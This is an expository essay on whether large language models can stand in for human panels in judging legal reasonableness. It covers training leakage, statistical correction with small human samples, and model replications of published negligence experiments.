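# Testing whether AI models can simulate a reasonable person's legal judgments

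## What a simulated reasonable person is and what it is compared with

The reasonable person is an imaginary figure used by courts. Judges and juries compare what a driver, a landlord or an advertiser did with what this person would have done, understood or accepted in the same situation. A simulated reasonable person is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that a researcher has prompted to answer a legal question as an ordinary person would, usually over many runs. Researchers have begun to treat the answers as estimates of what ordinary people would say. To test these estimates, they mostly put the same questions to a human panel, a sample of people whose answers serve as the benchmark.

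The American contract case *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999) shows why such a tool would be useful. PepsiCo ran a television commercial for a promotion in which customers collected points and exchanged them for items such as T-shirts and sunglasses. At the end of the commercial, a teenager lands a Harrier fighter jet beside his school, and a caption lists the jet at 7,000,000 points. John Leonard noticed that he could buy points for ten cents each. He raised about $700,000 and sent PepsiCo a check with an order for one jet, which cost roughly $23 million. PepsiCo refused, and the dispute went to court.

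Judge Kimba Wood dismissed Leonard's claim without a trial, in an opinion that Mark (2024) reprints for law students in *Contracts Class Simulation*. She asked what "an objective, reasonable person would have understood the commercial to convey", so neither PepsiCo's intentions nor Leonard's own reading counted. Leonard argued that a federal judge comes from too narrow a slice of society to know how the young audience saw the ad, and that a jury with members of the "Pepsi Generation" should decide. Wood rejected that argument. She also refused to let him find out how other viewers had responded, because other people's belief in the offer would not make the belief any more or less reasonable. According to a passage kept in the shortened opinion in Open Casebook's *Introduction to contracts and these course materials*, a judge may decide such a question alone when the words and actions are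 so clear that reasonable people could not differ over their meaning. That sounds like a claim about how much people agree, and Wood had no data on it. The appeals court affirmed for substantially her reasons, in a brief unsigned decision on FindLaw.

The law professor Yonathan Arbel thinks simulation should fill this gap. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) asks what tools a judge alone in chambers has for learning what teenagers made of the ad. By one estimate, each survey costs the federal government $65,000, and a mock trial can cost a litigant about as much. Arbel suggests that a simulated study might have made Wood less confident. That may be so, but Leonard would still have lost, because Wood also held that the commercial was an advertisement and not an offer, and that the alleged contract lacked the signed writing that New York law requires. The case also can't be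 used to test a model today, because the opinion and decades of commentary on it are probably in the training data (a problem known as training leakage), so a model's verdict on the Pepsi ad may only show recall.

### Facts, values and mixtures of the two

Lawyers distinguish standards from rules, and reasonableness is a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, fixes in advance what counts as compliance, while a standard leaves somebody to judge. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a spill in a grocery store. The store must take reasonable care under the circumstances, rather than mop up within a fixed time such as three minutes, because a delay that is fine in an empty aisle may be careless in a crowded one.

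Ordinary opinion can settle more under some legal standards than others. To decide whether an advertisement misleads, a regulator needs to know what its audience takes it to mean. This is a factual question that a good survey could in principle answer.

Other standards concern what people ought to do. In accident law the best-known version is the Hand formula, after the American judge Learned Hand. It treats the omission of a precaution as negligent if

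B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the loss if the accident happens. Take a $100 handrail that removes a 1 percent chance of a $50,000 injury. Its expected benefit is $500, so leaving it out is negligent on this view, whatever the neighbors do or think. Antitrust law's ban on "unreasonable" restraints of trade is similarly remote from lay opinion, as Patel and colleagues point out.

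In negligence cases, courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it does not decide the matter. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, the owners of a tugboat without a reliable radio argued that other owners did without one too. Judge Learned Hand replied that some precautions are so imperative that universal neglect of them is no excuse. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) quotes a British judge, Lord Reed, who went further in discussing the "man on the Clapham omnibus", the English forerunner of the reasonable person. Reed wrote in 2014 that testimony from actual passengers on that bus would be irrelevant, because the court applies a legal standard rather than tallying opinions.

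This limits what comparison with a human panel can prove. If a simulation matches a panel exactly, the researcher knows that it reproduces what those people think, including what they think others ought to do, but not whether they are right. If the panel and the simulation agree that the missing handrail was acceptable, both are wrong under the Hand formula. For misleading advertising, agreement with the right panel is nearly enough to show that the simulation is correct. For negligence, it shows only that the simulation reproduces what people expect of each other, and a judge or jury has to decide whatever else the standard requires.

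Two complications follow from distinctions that Tobia draws. First, people's beliefs about what is typical can differ from what is typical, so asking a panel about the average delay on a building project reveals what its members believe about delays, not how long delays are. Second, some theorists hold that negligence law should enforce the community's own values. If they are right, the panel's opinions about proper conduct are what the court needs, and a panel can validate much more. Whether negligence law should do this is a legal choice that can't be settled with data.

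### How a simulation is run

The researcher chooses a model and writes a vignette, a short case for the model to judge. Many researchers add a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described individual. One of Arbel's personas is Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leans Democrat, owns her home and has an IQ of 102. The prompt tells the model to answer with her knowledge, values and beliefs. She is a simulated respondent who, like a juror, must work out what a reasonable person would do, and is not herself the reasonable person.

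Each answer comes from a fresh session, a run of the model with no memory of other runs, which researchers get by using the model's programming interface. A model that sees two versions of a case side by side can pick up which difference the researcher cares about and adjust its answers to fit. Researchers remove this cue by randomly assigning each session to only one version. Arbel calls this design a silicon randomized controlled trial, with sessions in place of human subjects, and uses it to repeat three published experiments on lay judgment.

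A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it samples each word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely option. Patel and colleagues left temperature at its default of 1 and asked twenty-six models each question twenty times, for up to 520 answers per question. They used no personas. They gave the models nearly the same introduction as their human panel, with an added instruction to return only a number. They then removed unusable replies and extreme values.

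The simulation produces a verdict (negligent or not), a rating or an amount. Arbel's negligence experiment combines a verdict with the respondent's confidence in it to make a 21-point score, while Patel and colleagues collected amounts, such as hours of notice or dollars for a permit. The type of output affects how much a later comparison can reveal. A comparison of verdicts alone treats two respondents who both answer "negligent" as agreeing completely, even if one was nearly undecided and the other had no doubt.

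### The same answer again, and the answer people would give

A simulation is reliable if it gives the same answer when a researcher runs it again, and valid if it gives the answer people would give. Researchers can easily show reliability and may be tempted to mistake it for validity.

For example, Patel and colleagues asked how many hours of notice a landlord should reasonably give before entering a tenant's home for repairs. Most of the models answered 24 run after run, and the middle half of all the models' answers were identical. Human answers varied far more and tended to be higher. The models had in effect turned a standard into a rule, and anyone who looked only at the repeated runs would have concluded that the question has a firm answer. More sessions would not have exposed the problem, because repetition averages out the randomness of sampling but not errors that all the sessions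 share.

A simulation can also be valid in some respects and not in others. Suppose a human panel allows a grocery store, on average, ten minutes to clean up a spill on a quiet morning and four minutes on a busy Saturday. A simulation might get the direction right (less time on Saturday) but the size wrong, dropping by one minute instead of six. It might get both right but the level wrong, answering thirty minutes and twenty-four. Or it might match the panel's averages but miss the spread, answering ten minutes in every session for the quiet morning when half the panel said five and half said fifteen. Which failure matters depends on the use. A lawyer who wants to know whether a fact will hurt a client can still use a simulation that gets the level wrong. A court that wants to know whether reasonable people could differ, which was the question in *Leonard*, needs one that gets the spread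 right.

### Whose answers count

There is no neutral group of humans for a simulation to match. The obvious candidate is the general public, which in practice means people paid to take online surveys. In Patel and colleagues' panel, about 59 percent of those who judged the reasonable amounts held at least a bachelor's degree, well above the share among American adults. Under 3 percent were between 18 and 24, and nobody was younger, so such a panel could provide little evidence of how teenagers saw a Pepsi commercial.

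Some legal standards concern a narrower group than the whole population. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, judges advertising aimed at children, the elderly or the terminally ill by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. Some courts have used a "reasonable woman" standard in sexual harassment cases. A simulation that closely matches the whole population may still be wrong about these groups.

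Jurors are a different benchmark from survey respondents because they hear evidence and instructions and deliberate together before they answer. Leonard relied on the harassment case *Gallagher v. Delaney*, in which an appeals court preferred a jury because a federal judge lacks current experience of how people behave at work. Wood replied that courts routinely decide for themselves how a reasonable person would read an alleged offer.

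The remaining option is to compare the model with lawyers or judges, and the choice of group can reverse a result. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant appeared and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy, which is legally irrelevant, influenced the judges but not GPT-4o or the students who took part in the same experiment. So on this point the model passes if the benchmark is students and fails if it is federal judges. The model also followed the law as written more closely than the judges did, which is a problem for using agreement with humans as the measure of quality.

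### What people do when they judge reasonableness

Experiments with human subjects give some idea of what a simulation of lay judgment has to reproduce. Tobia tested whether people equate the reasonable with the average, with the ideal or with neither. In the most relevant of three experiments, 217 people recruited online estimated thirteen quantities of legal interest, such as weeks of construction delay or the interest rate on a loan. Separate groups gave the average amount, the ideal amount, the reasonable amount, and the reasonable amount with a legal setting described. For the time allowed to return a product, the mean answers were four weeks for the average, six for the ideal and five for the legally reasonable. Eleven of the thirteen legally reasonable amounts fell between the average and the ideal, compared with about a third expected by chance. The two earlier experiments used everyday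 quantities, such as hours of television per day, and the reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of 20 items in one and 18 of 20 in the other.

Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid, partly statistical and partly prescriptive. The in-between pattern is strong evidence for this. Tobia also ran regressions predicting the logarithm of each reasonable amount from the logarithms of the average and the ideal, which together explained 99 percent of the variation. That is less impressive than it looks, because the items range from a few weeks to hundreds of dollars, so almost any sensible estimate of an item predicts any other. The average alone explained 92 percent and the ideal alone 97 percent. Without the legal setting, the average added too little to pass Tobia's corrected threshold for significance. And since different people supplied the different estimates,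 the data describe groups and do not show that any one person blends an average with an ideal.

Even so, the finding matters for anyone who builds a simulation, because a model that answers with either common practice or best practice will tend to miss the human answer, in opposite directions. For this reason, Patel and colleagues asked roughly half of their 500 participants for ideal amounts, to see which way the models' answers leaned.

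In many cases jurors must picture a reasonable person in the defendant's situation and decide how much that person should resemble the defendant. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg studied this in *How to make a reasonable person* (2026), using eleven fictional cases. In one, Nadia, a software engineer whose husband has beaten her before, shoots him during a new attack. Each defendant had fifteen features: five demographic facts, five traits or tastes and five actions. First, 150 people rated how relevant each feature was to the outcome, how much control the defendant had over it and how normal it was. Then 200 other people, in four groups of 50, used the features in different ways.

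One group picked the defendant's features that a reasonable person would share, which came to 59 percent of the features. Another group picked those that a reasonable person would not share, which came to only 6 percent, nearly all of them actions. Normality best predicted which features people kept, with each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplying the odds by 3.7. The features they changed were abnormal and under the defendant's control. Many features were neither kept nor changed. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people imagine only the parts of a person that the case requires, rather than a complete individual.

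The last group rated, from 0 to 100, how right it was to apply particular versions of the standard, such as "a reasonable woman" in Nadia's case. A generic reasonable person averaged 68. Versions with a demographic feature averaged 55, with many ratings near 0 or 100 and few in the middle. Wu and colleagues have not yet worked out whether this is because people disagreed with each other or because some features were rated much higher than others. If people disagreed with each other, a simulation that always answers 55 would match the panel's average but almost none of its members' individual ratings.

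## What theory requires before simulated answers can stand in for human ones

A model may match a human panel on ten vignettes and still be wrong about an eleventh that no panel has judged. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) set out what would have to be true for a researcher to rely on the model in such a case. They divide current practice into three strategies, which differ in when human participants enter the study.

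### Three strategies

Under "validate then simulate", the researcher compares the model with people on some cases and, if the match seems close enough, uses the model alone on related cases. Arbel's proposal follows this approach, with judges running their own simulated studies after the three repeated experiments. Hullman and colleagues call the approach heuristic, because no statistical argument establishes how close is close enough or how far the match extends. Some researchers have generalized broadly from such a match. One group checked its model on a sample of psychology experiments and concluded that it could predict behavior "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

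Under "simulate then validate", researchers use the model first and then test its most promising results on people. A lawyer might run forty versions of a warning label through a model and then pay for a human panel on the two that look clearest. The model's mistakes do less harm here because people check whatever it selects. But many effects in social science are small, so a slight bias in the model can produce many false leads. In one set of simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, the model got the direction right for ten of twelve effects, and the two it missed were among the smaller ones. The human panel also can't correct the model when it wrongly ranks a good label low, because the panel never sees that label.

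In statistical correction, the researcher collects a small human sample, uses it to estimate the model's error, and removes that error from a larger set of simulated answers. Hullman and colleagues consider this the only one of the three fit for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. A party that offers simulated answers in court as proof of how consumers read a label is making a confirmatory claim, so the stricter standard should apply to it too.

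### Training leakage

A model can replace people without any correction only if two conditions hold. Hullman and colleagues take both from *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024), a paper written for economists. The paper treats the model as a black box that turns text into text, and derives conditions that apply however the model works inside.

One condition is no training leakage. Leakage inflates a model's score when the test vignettes are more likely than others to be in its training data and the model does better on vignettes it was trained on. Both are likely when the vignettes come from published experiments. A researcher who tests a model on these vignettes and then applies it to a new dispute is assuming that it performs as well on unfamiliar material.

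Ludwig and colleagues tested for leakage using 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. When they gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked it to write the rest, it completed 344 of them word for word. They also asked it to predict from the description whether each bill had passed, and it was right 91.2 percent of the time for the House and 92.5 percent for the Senate. They attribute this accuracy to leakage too, but it is weak evidence, because only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 percent the Senate, so predicting failure every time would have scored higher. The verbatim completions are much more convincing, and they probably understate the leakage, since a model can benefit from a text without being able to recite it.

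Telling the model to forget does not help. When Ludwig and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after a bill's introduction, it still completed 330 descriptions exactly. With financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

A more recent warning sign comes from *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which expresses a model's accuracy as a number of people. A model is worth 20 respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as polling 20 people at random. The strongest model tested, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running and much-cited American survey, but only between 13 and 79 on six other survey programs. Bang and colleagues suspect that memorization explains the higher figure on the General Social Survey.

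### Ways round leakage

The simplest way to guard against memorization is to write the vignettes after the model's training cut-off. Unpublished vignettes also work, if the researcher knows everywhere they have been shared. Bang and colleagues used 250 poll questions released between October 1 and November 6, 2026, after all sixteen of their models had been trained. The models' answers were as informative as those of 7 to 49 respondents on the new polls and 6 to 23 on the older surveys, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both. The higher scores probably reflect geography, since the new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better. So memorization may explain the odd result on the General Social Survey, but it does not explain the models' general accuracy.

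This remedy works only if the stated training cut-off is accurate and the model doesn't change. Ludwig and colleagues warn that developers of closed models may keep updating them without notice. One group that sent GPT-4o the same prompt over several months got different results. Researchers who send new vignettes to a closed model may also be adding them to its next training set, so the vignettes may no longer be new to later versions of the model.

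When a model's training data is open, researchers can search it for the vignette. But according to Hullman and colleagues, the models found to imitate people best are mostly large proprietary ones whose developers do not release the data. Testing an open model on a vignette absent from its training data provides little evidence about a stronger closed model.

The third remedy works even if some of the material has leaked. The researcher defines a complete set of vignettes, draws some at random and asks people to judge them. In the grocery store spill example, six delays, four levels of crowding, five kinds of spill and three staffing levels make 360 possible vignettes. A random draw of 60 is independent of what the model's developer collected, so leaked vignettes appear in the sample about as often as in the full set. Any advantage from memorization is therefore about the same in both, and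 the model's accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 360.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, did this on a much larger scale with games. In the original game, each of two players names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that amount, plus a bonus for naming exactly one less than the other player. Manning and Horton varied the range, the bonus and the rules to define 883,320 games. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. Months earlier, they had fixed their simulated players' instructions, which described different depths of strategic reasoning. In the average game, the simulated players gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o did without the instructions. Because the draw was random, the confidence interval around that figure applies to the whole set of games.

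Their mathematics implies that once each game has a few human answers, precision depends mainly on the number of games rather than the number of people per game. The same applies to legal vignettes, so a researcher with 1,500 participants learns more about a model's general accuracy from 500 vignettes judged by three people each than from five vignettes judged by 300 each.

The researcher also needs to hold out part of the sample. If the researcher tries several prompts and keeps the one that fits best, its fit on those vignettes will overstate its accuracy, so accuracy has to be measured on vignettes that played no part in the choice. The held-out vignettes should also differ enough from the others to expose a prompt that merely states the answer. Manning and Horton give the example of a game in which one player divides $20 with another. A model told to offer between $6 and $9 at random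 could match the human offers perfectly, even in a held-out part of the same data, but the instruction makes no sense when the player has only $5 to divide.

Random sampling gives a guarantee only about the model's average accuracy over the defined set of vignettes. The model may still be badly wrong on a particular vignette, and the guarantee does not cover vignettes outside the set. This limit matters a great deal in law because real disputes are not drawn at random from a researcher's set of vignettes.

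Few researchers have used any of these remedies. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that compared models with human data and found three that tested predictions of new data. In one, GPT-3, trained on data up to October 2019, reproduced the split between American liberals and conservatives over Covid-19 policies. In another, models poorly predicted what people would pay for unfamiliar products, such as toothpaste in odd flavors. The third used a large replication set that included unpublished experiments, and GPT-4 did about as well on those as on the rest. It was also the only one of the 53 to compare the model's predictions of new data with human forecasts of the same data.

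### Errors that average zero

Even if there is no leakage and the model's answers are close to the human ones, the errors must also leave the target quantity unchanged. What this requires depends on the quantity. If the target is an average, the errors must average zero. If it is a difference between two groups, the errors must have the same average in both. A model that is one point too harsh on everybody therefore gets the average wrong but the difference right. It is harder to notice when a model gets the overall average right but the difference wrong.

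Hullman and colleagues demonstrate it with a two-group regression, which is easy to put in legal terms. Respondents rate a defendant's blame from 0 to 10. Half the vignettes have an individual as defendant (Z = 0) and half a company (Z = 1). The regression is

blame = b₀ + b₁ × Z + noise,

so b₁ is the extra blame that falls on companies. Say that people give individuals 5.0 on average and companies 5.5, which makes b₁ equal to 0.5. The model is 0.3 too lenient toward individuals and 0.3 too harsh toward companies, so it gives 4.7 and 5.8. Its errors average zero, and its overall mean of 5.25 is exactly right. But it puts the extra blame at 1.1, more than twice the true figure.

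In general, the simulated answers give

b₁ + Cov(Z, error) / Var(Z).

Here the covariance is 0.15 and the variance of Z is 0.25, so the estimate is 0.6 higher than the true difference of 0.5. If the model's errors, each 0.3 on an eleven-point scale, ran in the opposite direction, its ratings would be 5.3 for individuals and 5.2 for companies. This would reverse the finding, since companies would seem to attract slightly less blame than individuals.

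In a silicon randomized trial, random assignment ensures that the sessions in the two arms are alike, but it does not remove the error in how the model responds to the wording of each version. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Perkowski, which states that such trials require the model's bias to be the same under both versions of the vignette. If the bias also varies with the simulated individual, the researcher must also assume that the interaction between the two kinds of bias averages out.

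Even a fairly accurate model can distort a study's results. Hullman and colleagues report a 2024 computer simulation by Egami and colleagues in which predicted yes-or-no labels matched the ones a human would assign 90 percent of the time. Using the predicted labels in a regression as if they were human labels produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, contained it about 40 percent of the time. The intervals accounted for random sampling but treated every label as correct.

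Ludwig and colleagues prove more generally that even a model guaranteed never to be off by more than some small amount is not a safe substitute in every analysis, because its errors may correlate with the variable of interest. Only a model that reproduces the human answers everywhere is safe for all purposes. They also show that the problem arises in practice. They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts each, and then related the labels to stock returns. The estimated relationship changed in size, and sometimes in direction, with the choice of model and prompt.

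Checking models against each other can't replace checking them against people, because models tend to make the same errors. Bang and colleagues found that their two strongest models were much closer to each other than either was to the truth. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time. If the errors had been unrelated, all sixteen models together would have been worth 207 respondents on the older surveys. The best combination of them was worth 25, and the best model alone was worth 23. The agreement among Patel and colleagues' twenty-six models on 24 hours' notice is therefore weak evidence that people would say 24 hours.

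To check the second condition directly, a researcher needs human answers to the question being studied. But as Hullman and colleagues note, a researcher with enough of those answers to be confident of the result would not need the simulation. Statistical correction avoids this problem because it works even when the model is inaccurate.

### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces this idea to survey statisticians who, from the 1980s, combined a small random sample with predictions for a larger population. The best-known modern version is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

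Suppose the target is the average human answer to a set of cases. The researcher has simulated answers to N cases, and both human and simulated answers to another n cases, usually far fewer. A case here is a vignette together with a description of the person judging it. On each of the n shared cases, the gap is the human answer minus the model's answer. The corrected estimate is

mean of the N simulated answers + mean gap on the n shared cases.

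If both sets of cases come from the same population, the model's bias cancels. A model whose answers average half a point too high raises the first term by half a point and lowers the second by the same amount. The estimate therefore equals the human mean on average, however inaccurate the model is.

The price is paid in precision. The two terms come from separate samples, so their variances add, and the variance of the estimate is

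Var(model) / N + Var(gap) / n,

as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) sets out. Simulated answers are cheap, so N can be large and the first part tiny. Nearly everything then depends on how much the gap varies from case to case. A constant gap, even a large one, does no harm, because a few people are enough to measure it.

Here is an invented example. People rate the reasonableness of a delay from 1 to 7. A researcher runs 2,000 simulated answers, which average 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. On 100 shared cases the people average 4.0 and the model 4.5, so the mean gap is −0.5 and the corrected estimate is 4.1. The human answers have a standard deviation of 1.8 and the gap one of 1.5. The variance is

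0.8² / 2,000 + 1.5² / 100 = 0.0003 + 0.0225 = 0.0228,

and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.15. The 100 people alone would give 1.8 / √100 = 0.18. To reach 0.15 without the model, the researcher would need about 142 people, so the simulation has added the equivalent of 42.

The uncorrected simulation would have looked far more precise, with a standard error of 0.8 / √2,000, or about 0.02. But its 95 percent interval, about 4.56 to 4.64, is far from the corrected estimate.

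If the model's answers are uncorrelated with the people's, the correction makes the estimate less precise, though still unbiased. The gap between the two then contains the variation of both, and its standard deviation rises to √(1.8² + 0.8²), or about 2.0. The standard error becomes about 0.20, so the 100 people give only as much precision as 83 would without the simulation.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, to prevent this loss. The estimate becomes

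human mean + λ × (model's mean on the N cases − model's mean on the n shared cases).

With λ = 1 this is the plain correction, and with λ = 0 it is the human mean alone. The data determine the weight. For a mean, the formula that Hullman and colleagues give is

λ = N / (N + n) × Cov(human, model) / Var(model).

An uninformative model's answers have a covariance near zero with people's answers, so the model gets a weight near zero. In the invented example, the weight λ is about 1.2. It is above 1 because the model's answers are bunched too closely together, so a one-point difference between two of them goes with a larger difference between people's answers.

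| Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people alone | 0.180 | 100 |
| Plain correction, informative model | 0.151 | 142 |
| Plain correction, uninformative model | 0.198 | 83 |
| Weighted correction, informative model | 0.150 | 144 |
| Weighted correction, uninformative model | 0.180 | 100 |

The formulas have two consequences for legal simulations. First, adding more sessions soon stops helping. Even with an unlimited number of simulated answers, the plain correction would rise only from 142 to 144. Second, the model must predict which cases get high answers and which get low ones. If a panel judges a single vignette, the cases differ only in who is answering, so the model can help only if the prompt describes the respondents in a way that predicts their views. Sessions without personas, like those of Patel and colleagues, differ from each other only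 by chance, so they would add nothing to a panel judging a single vignette.

### How large the gains have been

A gain equivalent to 42 extra people per hundred would be unusually good. Hullman and colleagues report a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which raised the effective human sample to at most 11,275. Another study, which used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys, increased the effective sample by up to 14 percent. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) found even smaller gains in two American government-funded surveys. For estimating averages, the best language-model predictions were equivalent to adding 2.6 percent more respondents to the National Health Interview Survey and 2.8 percent more to the General Social Survey. A conventional prediction model did better in the health survey,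 at 12.2 percent.

Corrections have worked better for labeling documents. Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 congressional bills, used human topic labels for only 250 bills in each sample, and had models label all 5,000. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were close to unbiased and had confidence intervals with about the right coverage. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the human labels alone. But trained annotators mostly agree on whether a bill concerns health or defense. People disagree about what is reasonable, and some answer the same question differently on different days, so their answers are harder for any model to predict.

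So it is doubtful that the correction is worth the trouble when a panel is small and cheap. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's error reliably would be just as happy with those answers alone. For one vignette, I expect the answer is usually yes. Correction is easier to justify with many vignettes and too little money to put each to a full panel. *Rectification Difficulty* adds that the gap varies more on some questions than on others, and proposes using earlier surveys to predict which ones, so that the human answers go to the questions the model handles worst.

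### What the correction still assumes

The human sample must represent the people whose views matter, or the researcher must know how to reweight it. Otherwise, a correction based on a panel with too many graduates pulls the simulated answers toward graduates' views. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) develops a related method, design-based supervised learning, which gives valid confidence intervals even when the model's labels are inaccurate, but only if the researcher knows each case's chance of receiving a human label. That chance is easy to know when sampling documents from an archive, but harder when people volunteer for online surveys.

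The shared cases must also be new to the model. This rules out training the model on the human answers later used to correct it, though it doesn't rule out all leakage. Choosing a prompt because it fits those answers creates the same problem, since the gap between the model's answers and human ones will look smaller on the shared cases than it is elsewhere.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies over many repetitions with reasonably large samples. A particular sample of 100 people can still be unrepresentative by chance, and if researchers also use those 100 people to choose λ, the guarantee of doing no worse than with people alone is only approximate. Some corrections rely even more on large samples. One that Hullman and colleagues describe fits a statistical model of the error and subtracts the predicted error from each simulated answer. This correction is unbiased only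 as the sample grows very large, and only if the researcher has modeled the error well.

Finally, the correction applies only to the quantity for which there are human answers. Correcting the average does not correct the spread, and human answers about grocery spills do not correct simulated answers about landlords. Bang and colleagues study two ways to relax this limit, both of which add assumptions.

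One approach is to treat the model as a fixed number of extra respondents, estimated from its record on similar questions. If the model is worth 23 respondents, combining its answers with those of 100 real people gives an estimate worth 123 respondents. This approach does not require human answers to the new question to measure the error, but the figure of 23 is an average over many questions. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. That is more acceptable for a polling firm with hundreds of questions than for a litigant, who has only one and cannot tell whether it belongs to the worst tenth.

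The other is to estimate the model's error from a related question. Suppose a model estimates that 60 percent of people would call a delay unreasonable in a new vignette and 50 percent in an old one, for which a panel's answer was 58 percent. Adding the model's 10-point difference to the panel's figure gives 68 percent for the new vignette. Any error common to both simulated answers cancels. If the two errors are equal in size and have a correlation of 0.8, the adjusted estimate is worth two and a half times as many respondents as the model's own answer. At a correlation of 0.5 the adjustment brings no gain, and below that it makes the estimate worse.

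Putting real answers in the prompt can also help. With no human data, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents on weekly American polls. Adding twelve other models raised that to just under 33. Showing Claude the real results for three other questions from the same survey raised it to 38, and showing it the results for half the survey raised it to 50. The source of the results mattered more than their date. On four of the five weekly reports, results from other pollsters in the same week raised the figure only from 30 to 31, while results from the same survey raised it to 54.

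## Repeating experiments on lay judgment with models

Statistical correction needs new human answers to each question being studied. Repeating an experiment that already has human results is cheaper, and it tests whether a model's answers change as people's did. Arbel did this with three published studies of lay judgment, on negligence, consent and fine print.

In the silicon randomized trial described earlier, each session includes only one version of a vignette, and the researcher compares the average answers to the different versions. Nobody knows whether a rating of 6 from a model means the same as a 6 from a person, so Arbel does not require the raw scores to agree. A model counts as aligned with people if its answers shift in the same direction as theirs and the shift is statistically reliable.

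This test is easy to pass, since a model that reacted to every change of facts in a random direction would pass half the time. It also doesn't measure the size of the shift, the level of the answers or their spread. Arbel reports sizes and levels too, which are more informative.

All eight models were from 2025. Four are American (GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4-Fast), three are Chinese (Qwen 3 Max, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1), and one is French (Mistral Medium). Arbel ran each study twice, once with persona prompts and once without. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the runs with personas.

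### Negligence

In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) asked whether people judge a missing precaution by what others do or by what it costs. Ninety-nine Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read Delaware's standard jury instruction on negligence and then acted as jurors in four cases. In one case, a man suffers burns in a road accident that reinforced trucks would have prevented. Participants learned that either 10 or 90 percent of those in the trucking company's position would have bought such trucks, and that the trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 extra. Under the Hand formula, failing to buy the trucks is negligent only at the lower price.

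Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A verdict of negligent scores 11 plus that rating, and a verdict of not negligent scores 10 minus it. On this scale, which Jaeger calls a 21-point scale, common practice changed the average by 4.98 points, from 10.27 to 15.25. Cost changed it by 1.11 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.134).

Arbel ran the same experiment on seven models, with 99 personas each. Common practice moved the models' scores by 9.71 points, and cost moved them by 4.41. Like people, six of the models gave more weight to common practice than to cost, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reverse. Three further experiments by Jaeger clarify the human benchmark.

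| Respondents | Effect of common practice (90% against 10%) | Effect of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger, Experiment One: 99 people | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| Jaeger, Experiment Two: 111 people, larger cost difference | 3.02 | −0.18 |
| Jaeger, Experiment Three: 60 people | 3.97 | not varied |
| Jaeger, Experiment Four: 53 people, individual defendants | 6.91 | not varied |
| Arbel: seven models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 |
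| Arbel: seven models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 |

The models' response to common practice is larger than any effect Jaeger found. Part of the gap comes from the design. People judged four cases in a row, while each model session included only one, so the fairest comparison is with the first case each person decided. The human effect on that case in Experiment One was 6.0 points, still well below the models' 9.71. Confidence may explain some of the rest. A respondent who switches verdict with a confidence of 9 both times moves 19 points, while one who switches with a confidence of 2 moves 5. Arbel's averages do not separate verdicts from confidence, so it is unclear whether the models changed their verdicts more often than people did or were just more confident in them.

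The cost result is a bigger problem. Arbel offers two explanations. The models may have learned from legal texts that cost ought to matter, or people may care about cost a little and Jaeger's sample was too small to show it. Arbel suggests a larger human study to decide between them, but Jaeger's Experiment Two already provides most of the evidence such a study would. It used a few more people and a far larger difference in cost, with the precaution costing either one-ninth of the expected loss or nine times as much. The effect of cost was −0.18 (p = 0.787). Jaeger's figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1.5 to 1.1. Even the upper end is a quarter of the models' 4.41, so the first explanation looks much better.

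Experiment Two also casts doubt on the models' ranking of practice above cost. How far each factor moves a score depends partly on how strongly the vignette varies it. Jaeger ran the second experiment for this reason, and practice still affected people's scores more than cost did. Arbel repeated only the first experiment with models. Models that already respond to a moderate difference in cost might respond much more to an extreme one, and cost could then have the larger effect.

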